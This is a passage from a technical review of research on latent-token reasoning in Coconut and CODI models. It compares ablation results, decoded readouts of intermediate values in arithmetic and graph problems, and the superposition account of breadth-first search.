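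*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes Coconut's latents as mainly placeholders, because disturbing them has little effect on the model's reasoning. That fits the logic results but not the GPT-2 arithmetic results, where replacing Coconut's latents with averages removes more than three quarters of the model's accuracy.

### One model with three ways of answering

Shen and colleagues' Llama-based CODI model scored 24.7 points higher on arithmetic than a separate model trained only to give answers. Cywinski and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because CODI also learns from written steps. This extra training could improve the model even if its latents did nothing.

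They instead trained one CODI model to answer directly, after written steps, or after latents, depending on special tokens placed after the question. All three modes share the same weights, so the gap between direct and latent answers measures what the latents add when the model answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained twelve such models by adding a direct-answer term to the Coconut and CODI losses. On the logic sets, the accuracies of direct and latent answers differ by at most 0.4 points. This accounts for most of Coconut's apparent advantage on ProsQA, where the GPT-2 version scores 98.0% and a separate direct-answer model scores 76.0%. When one model learns all three modes, its direct and latent answers both score 94.2%.

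The arithmetic results are less uniform. The last column gives the latent accuracy of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's ordinary models, trained without the direct-answer mode.

| Model | Direct | Written steps | Latents | Latents, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% | 33.1% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% | 35.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
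| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% | 56.0% |

In all four cases, three-mode training lowers latent accuracy, by 5.6 to 22.3 points. For Coconut on GPT-2, the latents add nothing in the three-mode model, but replacing them with averages in the ordinary model lowers accuracy by 26 points. These findings are compatible because they concern different models. Training that rewards direct answers may teach a model to work out the answer while reading the question, so that the latents contribute little. The recall model's card gives this as the reason for leaving direct answers out.

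The three-mode comparison is therefore a good test of whether latents improve accuracy when the training is the same, but it can't establish whether an ordinary Coconut or CODI model depends on its latents.

### Why two CODI results disagree

For CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, Cywinski and colleagues found that latents raised GSM8k accuracy by 4.88 points, from 36.7% to 41.6%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed the same approach and found that latents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The direct scores are almost identical, at 36.7% and 36.1%, so the disagreement comes from the latent mode.

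With 1,319 test problems, chance could explain the 2.4-point loss, but it could hardly explain the whole gap of more than 7 points between the two results. A quirk in the evaluation also seems unlikely to explain Cywinski and colleagues' result, because another unreviewed model card, *CODI-Qwen3-8B (answer-only)* on Hugging Face, reports that their published model scored 41.5% in a separate run.

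Differences in training are a more promising explanation. According to that card, Cywinski and colleagues' published model started from an earlier CODI checkpoint. If so, it may have learned to use its latents before it learned to answer directly, which would favour the latent mode. They also trained it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The card describes their arithmetic data as steps written in sentences, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe used bare equations. The difference in data could help explain why written reasoning scored 42.1% in one study and 53.6% in the other, but it is less clear why that difference would make the latents more useful.

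The choice of checkpoint may also matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of the three validation accuracies, which may not be the one where latents help most. For Qwen3-8B, latent answers were 8.4 points more accurate than direct answers after the first epoch but only 3.4 points more accurate after the fifth, mainly because direct answers improved.

The warm start seems the most likely cause, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The effect may also differ between training runs or base models, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe themselves found a gain of 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2. A new CODI model may therefore not need its latents, even if an earlier one did.

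### Deleting one latent at a time

Tests on the whole series of latents don't show which ones matter. The answer-only card from Hugging Face reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B that removed single latents. For each problem, the developers recorded six latents, deleted one, and generated the answer from the other five without recomputing the later ones. The card numbers its latents from 1, so its first latent should be latent 0 here if it is counting the vectors that go back into the model.

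| Deleted | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k accuracy | 52.0% | 49.3% | 52.2% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 47.0% |

Latents 2 and 3 appear to matter most, and latent 1 appears dispensable. The card presents this as support for Cywinski and colleagues, who found intermediate values at latents 2 and 4, but the match is only partial because deleting latent 4 lowers the score by 1.5 points, less than deleting latent 3 or latent 0. The card gives no error margins, and the smallest loss, 0.9 points for latent 5, is about 12 problems.

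The losses are also not additive. The single deletions lower accuracy by about 12 points in total, but deleting all six latents lowers it by only 5. Keeping only latent 0 gives 44.5%, and swapping in all six latents from another problem gives 44.2%, both worse than having no latents. A gap or mismatch in the series can evidently lower accuracy by itself, so the loss from deleting one latent overstates how much useful information it held.

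Li and colleagues ran a related test on Coconut and CODI with three base models of up to four billion parameters. They set one latent to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and counted how often the answer changed. For several models, the answer changed on 10% to 20% or more of GSM8k problems, and zeroing a latent in the middle of the series often had the largest effect. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was mostly below 10%. These rates include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they don't measure lost accuracy.

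Deleting one latent may have little effect even if its contents matter, since another latent may hold the same value. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI readouts, the intermediate value 15 ranks first at latents 2, 4 and 6, so deleting latent 2 might change nothing even if the model needs the 15. Single deletions are therefore more useful for comparing latents after a test on the whole series has shown that the model needs them.

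### When a readout is worth interpreting

The tests should use the same checkpoint and kind of problem as the readout. The easiest first step is to remove all the latents and check that the model answers immediately. If almost every answer stays the same, the readout may describe what the vectors contain, but it shouldn't be used to explain the answers.

If many answers change, the next step is to replace the latents with averages. A last-layer readout is worth interpreting if this lowers accuracy by clearly more than the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for a single score on the GSM8k test set. The problems to study are those the model gets right with its own latents but wrong with the averages. Based on the accuracy figures, these make up at least 74% of correct answers for CODI on GPT-2. For Coconut on Llama the lower bound is only 16%, so a readout picked at random from its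 correct answers may well come from a problem it could also solve with the averages. A clear drop in accuracy shows that the model needs something in its latents, but showing that it needs the number in the readout requires patching specific values.

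## Reading numbers in arithmetic problems

Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 lose most of their arithmetic accuracy when averages replace their latents, so the numbers read from those latents may well be meaningful. Reading the latents one by one for a single problem shows which numbers appear, in what order, and what is missing. Researchers chose most of these problems as illustrations, so the examples show what a clear readout looks like but not how common one is.

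### The first published readouts

Hao and colleagues published one decoded Coconut latent, from one word problem, whose top tokens matched intermediate variables in the calculation. They write that the first latent "often" corresponds to such variables but don't give a count. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later decoded latents from more than a thousand problems and agree that Coconut's latents hold reasoning steps. In the Coconut readouts they print, however, latent 0 mainly shows the numbers that go into the first step. The result of that step ranks first only at latent 1, so someone who decodes only latent 0 could miss it.

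Shen and colleagues published more detail for CODI, listing each latent's top five decoded tokens and the ten tokens it attends to most. An attended token can be a word from the question or an earlier latent. In their main example, the decoded values are 20, 7 and 27, and the answer is 9. The position that decodes to 7 attends to a "1" and a "7" in the question. They interpret these as the inputs of a multiplication, but the model could also have copied the 7.

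Readers can check every step in the problem about Walt's walks (4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, 41 − 28 = 13). The table's last column gives the numbers among the attended tokens, and some of the published lists are cut short.

| Position | Top decoded tokens | Numbers among the attended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | 24, 16, 26, 21 | 4, 6, 41 |
| Latent 1 | punctuation | 24 (latent 0), 41 |
| Latent 2 | 28, "self", 32, 24 | 24 (latent 0), 4, 6, 41 |
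| Latent 3 | punctuation | 28 (latent 2), 24 (latent 0), 41 |
| Latent 4 | 28, "self", 32, 30 | 28 (latent 2), 24 (latent 0), 4 |
| Latent 5 | punctuation | 28 (latents 2 and 4) |
| Latent 6 | 28, "self", 32, 30 | 28 (latent 4), 24 (latent 0), 4 |
| Colon before the answer | 13 | 28 (latent 4), 41 |

The attended tokens include the right inputs for all three steps. For latents 0 and 2 this is weak evidence, because their lists include all three numerals in the question, so almost any calculation with those numbers would have matched. The row for the colon is more informative, because 28 and 41 are the only numbers in the published part of its list, and their difference is the answer.

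The 28 also appears three times. The problem has only two intermediate values, but the model has to produce its full series of latents, so it repeats the last value.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the decoded values account for everything CODI learns. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write only those values before its answer, for example "20, 7, 27" before the answer 9. This model scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with CODI's 43.7%. They conclude that CODI learns more than the decoded values. That may be true, but the models were also trained differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much information the decoded values leave out.

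### Coconut on crosswords and crabs

In the readout for Carmen's puzzles, the results 30, 40 and 70 rank first at latents 1, 4 and 6. The numbers being multiplied appear one latent before each product, just below a formatting marker. For the final addition, 30 appears again in second place at latent 5, right after 40. Latent 2 looks empty, since its top token is the end-of-text marker and the tokens below it include "whereas".

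Only the 30 appears where the division of latents in training would put it. Training replaced each written step with two latents, so the three steps would correspond to latents 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. Coconut's loss doesn't tie a latent to the step it replaced, so training gives no reason to expect a close match.

The 70 at latent 6 also needs careful interpretation. The model never receives latent 6 as an input, so the answer must come from elsewhere, perhaps from lower layers at the same position.

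Another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut readouts follows the same timetable. Monic has 4 fewer crabs than Bo, who has 40, and Rani has ten more than Monic. The question is how many they have together. The gold trace is:

40 − 4 = 36
36 + 40 = 76
36 + 10 = 46
76 + 46 = 122

The readout shows 36 at latent 1, 46 at latent 4 and 122 at latent 6, with 40 in second place at latent 5. Since 76 does not appear, Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the model skips computing it and adds all three people's crabs at the end (36 + 46 + 40 = 122). This route is valid, but a reader who looked only for the gold values would count the missing 76 as a failure.

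### CODI on yogurts

Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. The question is how much he spends in 30 days. The steps are 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75.

In the GPT-2 version of CODI, the top token is 60 at latent 0 and 15 at latents 2, 4 and 6. The latents between them decode mostly to punctuation, such as the closing brackets ">>" that follow each result in the training traces. The model correctly answers 75, but 75 doesn't appear in the latents.

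The four numbers from the question are also missing from the readout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that CODI doesn't encode them in its latents, or at least not in a form that the output layer can detect. It may not need to, because every latent position can attend to the question. To calculate 60 ÷ 4, for example, it could take the 60 from latent 0 and the 4 from the text.

A reader of this CODI model therefore has to reconstruct each step from its result. Coconut's readouts often include the inputs too, so reconstructing its steps requires less guessing.

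The layout is the same as in the Walt problem, with the first value at latent 0 and the second at latents 2, 4 and 6. This isn't an independent replication, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the GPT-2 checkpoint that Shen and colleagues released. Both readouts probably come from the same trained model.

### A readout that shows where an answer went wrong

Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at first. The steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut model based on GPT-2 answers 140.

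The model gets the first step right. The numbers 5 and 8 rank just below the marker at latent 0, and 40 ranks first at latent 1. Then 100 ranks second at latent 3, so the model has both numbers it needs for the second step. The result of that step should appear at latent 4, where 140 ranks first.

The correct answer, 60, doesn't appear among the published tokens for the latents. It appears only after the latents, ranked fifth at the end-of-thought token and sixth at the position that produces the answer, both times below 140. A search for the right answer among the top ten tokens would therefore find it here, even though the model got the problem wrong.

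Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model treats the allowance as money Bailey loses, which would make 100 + 40 the right calculation. The readout fits this explanation, but also a model that adds when a problem mentions receiving money and having a total. Operators rarely appear in readouts, so the reader can see that the second step went wrong but not why.

### Right values, wrong answers and a missing total

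Cywinski and colleagues studied 1,000 similar problems, which they made by filling in 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. Each problem takes three steps to solve. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

Their CODI model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, gives 8 a high probability at latent 2 and 16 a high probability at latent 4. Most other tokens at the latent positions have very low probabilities and are hard to interpret. The model's accuracy rises sharply once it is allowed five latents, which is when it first takes in the vector that holds the second value. A sixth latent does not improve accuracy further.

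Across all 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values have high probabilities even when the model answers incorrectly, so many of its errors probably happen in the last step, after the latents. Finding 8 and 16 in the latents therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will answer 24. In the allowance problem, by contrast, the wrong number was already visible at latent 4.

The number 24 does not appear in the latents. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to CODI removing the last written step from the training text. The teacher then has to do the final addition at the colon, and the student learns to match the teacher there. Latents that supply 8 and 16 are enough for that, so training does little to make the student calculate 24 earlier.

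The other readouts support this explanation. CODI's latents don't contain the 13 in the Walt problem or the 75 in the yogurt problem, whereas Coconut, which also trains on the last step, has 70 and 122 at latent 6. But Coconut and CODI differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to decode a CODI model trained with the last step included. Shen and colleagues trained one for their ablation but reported only its accuracy.

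### Values that appear out of order

Reading latents from left to right, like a written solution, can mislead, as one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples shows. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find the total. The steps are 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

Their CODI model, also based on Llama 3.2 1B, has 17 at latent 2 and 39 at latent 4, which looks like the expected order, but 39 is also the highest-ranked integer at latent 1, before 17 appears. The same thing happens when they change one number in the question. For each latent that has one of the two values, the table gives the highest-ranked integer.

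| Change to the question | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 becomes 20 | 39 | 17 | 39 | 17 | 780 | 780 |
| 22 becomes 23 | 41 | 18 | 41 | 18 | 410 | 410 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 37 | 16 | 37 | 16 | 367 | 370 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 16 | 400 | 380 |

In every version, the pair's total appears one latent before Izzy's count. The model may have worked out both while reading the question, or it may have calculated the total without Izzy's count, for example as 2 × 22 − 5. It could also have computed 17 in a lower layer, where a last-layer readout would miss it. So the values may not appear in the order the model calculates them.

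The two wrong answers result from errors at different steps. With 21 medals, the latents contain the right values, 16 and 37, and the model makes its error in the final multiplication. With a difference of 6, the total is already wrong at latent 1, where 40 ranks above the correct 38, which leads to the answer of 400.

### Longer chains of calculations

Word problems make it hard to study longer solutions, because there are often several valid routes to the answer. The chains of modular arithmetic that Liang and Pan used avoid this, because each has only one route. In symbols, the first value is $s_1 = x_1$, and each later value is

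$$s_t = s_{t-1} x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For example, if the inputs are 7, 9 and 3, then $s_2$ is 14, the remainder when 7 × 9 + 1 = 64 is divided by 50. The answer, $s_3$, is 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. This problem has two steps and one intermediate value, 14.

In Liang and Pan's three-layer CODI model, the intermediate value of a two-step problem appears in the readout throughout the latent phase. They confirmed this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a value from a hidden state. With the same method, they couldn't recover the last input, the 3 in the example, at the latent positions, but could easily recover it at the end-of-thought token and at the position that produces the answer. Several attention heads carry it there directly from the question. The last step therefore happens at the answer position, where the model combines the 14 from its latents with the 3 from the question.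 This matches the missing totals in CODI's word problems. Liang and Pan's training text also gives the final value only after the answer marker.

Three-step problems have two intermediate values, and both can usually be decoded. The first appears early in the latent phase, and the second is clearest near the end-of-thought token. In some training runs, only the second appears.

On problems with four or more steps, most intermediate values disappear from the readout. Usually only the last one before the answer remains, and sometimes the last two. On a five-step problem, for instance, $s_4$ can appear in the early latents and $s_5$ towards the end, but $s_2$ and $s_3$ don't.

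A shortage of latents doesn't seem to be the reason. On chains of 31 steps, Liang and Pan varied the number of latents from 1 to 20 and still found mainly the last one or two values. Their explanation is that the early values often matter little for the answer. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 can give only five results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so ten possible earlier values lead to each result. In general, multiplying by $x$ merges values in groups of size $\gcd(x, 50)$, the largest number that divides both $x$ and 50. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers merge nothing, so about 59% of steps discard some information. In a long chain, on average less than one step follows the last step that discards information.

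With a prime modulus such as 41, no step merges any values. The last intermediate value then disappears from the readout too, and the model fails to form a reliable intermediate value even on two-step problems. The model's accuracy on chains of up to 31 steps is also only 8.7%, compared with 44.0% for a modulus of 50. A model that rarely solves the task may have no correct intermediate values to decode, so this result doesn't show that it stores them in an unreadable form.

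Liang and Pan found a similar pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables and controlled how often a step merged values. This supports their explanation for tasks with a small, fixed set of possible values. It is less clear whether the explanation applies to word problems, because ordinary addition and multiplication by a non-zero number don't merge values. If early values disappear from the readouts of long word problems, there may be another reason.

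They also tested which part of CODI's training makes the late values readable. The values still appeared when they removed only the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, but not reliably when they also removed the task of writing out the steps. This fits the earlier evidence that latents become readable partly because the model also learns to write its steps.

### Do latents alternate between storing and computing?

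In the Walt and yogurt problems, every second latent holds a number. Goyal, Peters and colleagues proposed an explanation for this kind of pattern in *Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise it, CODI on GPT-2 places the inputs of a calculation in one latent and carries out the calculation in the next.

Numbering all the latents from 0 makes the readouts comparable. In the table, a plain number is the highest-ranked integer at a latent, and numbers in brackets rank just below a formatting marker. A dash means the published tokens include no number that clearly belongs to the solution. The medals row shows the version in which 10 becomes 20.

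| Model and problem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, GPT-2: Walt | 24 | – | 28 | – | 28 | – | 28 |
| CODI, GPT-2: yogurts | 60 | – | 15 | – | 15 | – | 15 |
| CODI, Llama: medals | – | 39 | 17 | – | 39 | 17 | – |
| Coconut, GPT-2: crosswords | (3, 10) | 30 | – | (5, 8) | 40 | (30) | 70 |
| Coconut, GPT-2: crabs | (4, 40) | 36 | – | (10) | 46 | (40) | 122 |
| Coconut, GPT-2: allowance | (5, 8) | 40 | – | (100) | 140 | – | (140) |

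CODI on GPT-2 does alternate, with values at latents 0, 2, 4 and 6. These are the odd-numbered latents if latent 0 is counted as the first, but the even-numbered ones if counting starts at $z_1$, using Shen and colleagues' labels. Two descriptions of the same model can therefore appear to contradict each other about which latents store values and which calculate.

Even with the numbering settled, the readouts don't show that the latents between the values calculate anything. Shen and colleagues suggest that these latents are placeholders or transitional states, and that the model may need more than one pass to complete a step. But in the Walt problem, the model has both intermediate values by latent 2 and does the last subtraction at the colon. The alternation continues through latents 3 to 6 even though there is no new value to find. The model may have learned to alternate from its written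 traces, where closing brackets follow every result, and the brackets in the readouts are compatible with either explanation.

The pattern is also less regular in other CODI models. In the medals problem, the Llama model has values at latents 1, 2, 4 and 5. Cywinski and colleagues, who used the same base model, found their two values at latents 2 and 4 and consider their results largely consistent with *Scratchpad Thinking*. The two studies may differ less than it seems. The medals readout ranks tokens without giving their probabilities, so the 39 at latent 1 could have a low probability.

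Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut doesn't follow the alternation. In the crossword and crab problems, its results come at latents 1, 4 and 6, and latent 2 appears to be empty. A rule based on odd and even positions would therefore miss some results. Coconut's readouts do fit the idea of storing inputs and then calculating more literally than CODI's, since the inputs of a step often appear one latent before its result. Because CODI's fixed pattern doesn't carry over to Coconut, a reader of a new model has to decode every latent before deciding which ones hold the values.

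## Reading entities in logic and graph problems

In the logic puzzles, the intermediate values are names instead of numbers. A ProsQA problem has about 23 names, and several may be possible next steps at any point, so a list of top tokens is hard to interpret without the graph. Researchers therefore group the names by their place in the graph and add up the probabilities in each group.

### Sorting the names into groups

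Rizvi-Martel and colleagues keep only the problem's entities in each readout and divide them into four groups, whose shares add up to 1. Suppose Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug, every dax is also a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. At the step that starts from dax, the groups are:

| Group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next | the next node on the path to the answer | wug |
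| Wrong neighbour | a node one link away that is not on the path | zug |
| Target | the final answer | blicket |
| Other | all remaining entities | gorple |

A model that works through the graph one step at a time should give wug the highest probability at this point and blicket the highest later. A model that follows several branches at once should divide the probability between wug and zug. A model that already has the answer should give blicket the highest probability from the start.

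The groups differ in size, so the same share can mean different things for different groups. If the probability were spread evenly over 23 names, the target and the correct next node would each get about 4%, and "other" would get most of the rest. A target share of 30% is therefore far above chance, but a 70% share for "other" may mean very little.

The grouping can also miss part of a broad search. After two steps, a model that follows every branch would hold the nodes after zug as well as those after wug. But the nodes after zug aren't neighbours of wug, so they would count as "other".

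### Coconut's original case for a search

Hao and colleagues argued in 2024 that Coconut explores several paths at once. In their example, Alex belongs to four categories, lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. When they ended the latent phase after one latent and let the model write the next step in words, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two latents, the highest was 0.87 for rorpus, which follows from grimpus, not from lempus.

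A greedy search would have continued from lempus, so Hao and colleagues infer that the first latent kept the grimpus branch open. They compare the process to breadth-first search, which visits every node one link away before any node two links away. Over the whole test set, they plotted the combined probability of the top one, two and three candidates. The gaps between these totals are clear after one latent and smaller after two, which they interpret as wide exploration followed by narrowing.

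They also suggest that keeping several branches open would help because the model could postpone its choice until the candidates are easier to judge. The model's probabilities separate right from wrong nodes better when a node is near the end of its branch.

The probabilities may not reflect what the latent holds, because they come from the model's written continuation, and the position that writes the name can attend to the whole question. That position could spread its probability over Alex's four categories even if the latent held none of them, just as an ordinary model gives several words some probability when the next word is uncertain. The change from lempus to rorpus shows that the model's output wasn't yet fixed on lempus, but it doesn't show that a latent stored the alternatives.

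Hao and colleagues also found that ProsQA accuracy rises with the number of latents. In that test, though, the model writes out every step that the latents don't cover, so with fewer latents it has more chances to invent a link or follow the wrong branch. Accuracy could therefore rise because the model writes fewer steps, whatever the latents do.

The Coconut paper's own ablations support this explanation. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, and a model trained only on questions and answers scored 76.7%. A model that went through the same training stages without latents scored 95.5%, and one with learned filler tokens in place of latents scored 96.6%. Almost all of Coconut's advantage over direct answering therefore comes from the staged training.

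### The answer at the first latent

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the same test-set plot differently. They write that the top candidate, which Hao and colleagues don't identify, is the model's final answer. The narrowing would then show growing confidence in an answer the model already had. They base this reading on their early-stopping test, in which Coconut gave the same ProsQA answers with no latents as with six.

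Taken literally, this doesn't fit the published example. Lempus is one step from Alex and rorpus is two, while ProsQA answers are at least three steps away, so neither can be the final answer. The difference is in what the model has to write after its latents, which is the next node if it has to continue a solution and the answer if it has to answer at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make a similar point about the example, expecting that Hao and colleagues would also have found the latents unnecessary if they had made the model answer immediately.

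So Dilgren and Wiegreffe are probably wrong about what the plot contains but right about the larger question. A model that can answer before its first latent doesn't need to search in its latents. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't rule out that it still does so, or that it searches while reading the question.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut's usual schedule of one latent per step, then decoded the latents for 300 validation problems and grouped the readouts. On five-step problems, the target had the largest share at every position. They ran the same analysis on 50 problems with a model that writes its steps. In that model, the correct next node had the largest share in the early steps and the target did only at the end, as expected if the model is following the path.

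Removing the latents made almost no difference to accuracy, either in GPT-2 or in SmolLM2, another family of small pretrained models:

| Fine-tuned model | With latents | Without latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a shortcut, finding the answer in a single pass over the question and then copying it from latent to latent. Their no-latent test is somewhat lenient because it compares only the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so the model can't be marked wrong for naming a third entity. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe let their models generate an answer freely and got the same result.

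Equal averages can hide changes on individual problems. Of the 500 test problems, the fine-tuned GPT-2 model solved 17 only with its latents. In those 17, the target's share is only about 25% to 35%, and "other" has about 70%. The latents may help with a few problems that the model can't solve in one pass. But the sample is small, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 model had no such problems.

PrOntoQA needs a different list of candidates, because its answers are "True" and "False". When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept only the entities, "other" had about 80% of the probability throughout, roughly what an even spread over twenty names would give. When they kept only the two labels, the correct one had about 93% just before the latents, about 60% during them, and a high share again afterwards. They take the dip as a sign that the latents do no useful work. The dip also shows that a model can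 have its answer while the readout of its latents looks undecided, since later positions can take the answer from the question.

### What the theory of superposition predicts

The best theoretical support for the search reading comes from Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, a team that includes several of Coconut's developers. A superposition here is a single vector that holds several nodes at once, as the sum of their embeddings. They prove that a transformer with two layers can solve the reachability problem behind ProsQA if each latent has the form

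$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the starting node, $|V_c|$ is the number of nodes in it, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. In their notation $t_0$ is the embedding of the starting node itself, so $t_1$ is latent 0 in the numbering used here.

Each new latent adds the nodes one link further out:

1. The first layer copies the two ends of every link in the question onto the token that marks the link.
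2. In the second layer, the current latent attends to the links that start at a node it already holds, and adds the nodes at their other ends.
3. A filter removes nodes with very small weights and makes the remaining weights equal.
4. At the end, an answer token compares how strongly the two candidates are present in the last latent and picks the stronger one.

For Rex, latent 0 would hold Rex and dax, latent 1 would add wug and zug, and latent 2 would add blicket. None of them would hold gorple, so the model would answer blicket without choosing between wug and zug.

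The proof assumes that all token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Latent 1 then has a dot product of 0.5 with each of its four nodes and 0 with every other token. This difference is hard to see in the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 40 tokens and the embeddings used as the unembedding matrix, softmax would give each of the four nodes 3.9% and every other token 2.3%. The dot products are therefore worth checking as well as the probabilities when reading a superposition, although trained models can produce longer vectors and sharper distributions.

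The number of latents required is at most the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. With written steps, the best known construction for a transformer of fixed depth uses a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave proving a strict separation to future work. Their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether training finds them.

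To test this, they trained a two-layer model from random weights on ProsQA problems of three or four steps, with one token for each node. It solved almost all of them, while a two-layer model that writes out its steps solved about 75% and a twelve-layer one solved 83%. They then took the dot product of each latent with the node embeddings and grouped the nodes by distance. Nodes within reach score higher than the rest, nodes whose distance in links equals the current step number score higher still, and those on the correct path score highest.

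The trained model therefore does something like the construction, but with unequal weights. It searches broadly at first and later concentrates on the correct path. At the first step, links on the correct path receive an average attention score of 2.54, compared with 2.12 for all links that start at the edge of the search. At the fourth step, the averages are 2.23 and 0.61.

This preference for the right path can't come only from training data that show the right node at each intermediate step. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version whose target at each step was instead a random node at the right distance. It also solved nearly every problem, and its latents favoured the correct path in much the same way. Both versions still learned from the correct final answers, which may be enough to produce the preference.

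### Why one demonstrated path can produce several nodes

*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified two-layer model to study why a model trained on a single path per problem learns to hold others too. It tracks how strongly a latent attends, over the course of training, to links that start at a node it already holds. If this attention is too weak, the latent attends to all links alike and the search makes no progress. If it is too strong, nodes with many incoming links get most of the weight, and the model may drop the right branch early. Under the paper's assumptions, the strength rises and then levels off, so several plausible nodes keep comparable weights.

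The analysis covers only the second layer and replaces softmax attention with a linear version. It assumes that the first layer already copies the links and that the previous latent is a correct superposition. It explains how the pattern can arise, but it explains much less about a twelve-layer pretrained model.

Their account also shows that the training differs from ordinary Coconut training in a way that affects readouts. At each stage the model produces some latents with no loss on them. The loss then applies to the token scores of the next vector, which should rank the next node on the path first. In later stages the model feeds that same kind of vector back as a latent, whereas ordinary Coconut training never compares a latent with a token. So when the correct next node leads the readout of one of these models, that is largely because the model was trained to rank it first. The probability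 on other nodes is more informative. It arises because a model that can't yet identify the right branch gets a lower loss by spreading its probability over the plausible ones.

### Removing the latents from models trained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues examined what the latents contain but did not test whether the model depends on them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did both, using GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. In the two-layer model, the correct next node has the largest share at the intermediate steps of four-step problems, but its wrong neighbours keep a substantial share. Removing the latents cuts accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

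The second figure is well below the 50% that a random choice between the two candidates would give, so the model must often name a different node or prefer the wrong candidate. This is probably because the model learns in training to give its final answer only after as many latents as there are steps. Part of the 81-point drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar format. Scoring only the two candidates, as in the test of the fine-tuned models, would make the results easier to compare.

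Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained deeper models, and later repeated each depth with three random seeds:

| Layers | One run: with latents | Without | Three runs: with latents | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

The two-layer result holds up, with an average drop of 65 points without latents. The four-layer average is nearly the same, but one of the three runs still scored 61.8% without them. With eight or twelve layers, the drop is 15 to 17 points.

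The repeated runs and the appendix readouts for three-step problems cast doubt on the paper's main-text conclusion that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts. In the models with eight and twelve layers, the target appears early and the intermediate nodes don't rank highest in turn, much as in fine-tuned GPT-2. There is therefore good evidence for a search in the latents only in models with two or four layers.

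### How wide the vectors have to be

A superposition needs room, because the model can separate the nodes in a sum only if their embeddings point in sufficiently different directions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues varied the width, meaning the number of coordinates in each vector, and found a large effect:

| Width | 2 layers: with latents | Without | 4 layers: with latents | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
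| 64 | 64.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% | 62.5% |
| 128 | 67.1% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 60.4% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 27.2% | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| 384 | 91.6% | 57.8% | 90.5% | 32.7% |
| 768 | 96.7% | 32.0% | 96.2% | 16.0% |

At widths of 64 and 128, the models do somewhat better than guessing and hardly use their latents. Models with above 90% accuracy depend on their latents heavily. The theoretical minimum width is of the order of the number of nodes, about 28 here, so trained models need to be far wider than the theory requires. Extra layers don't make up for a lack of width. Models with 64 coordinates or fewer reach only 68.3% accuracy, even with twelve layers.

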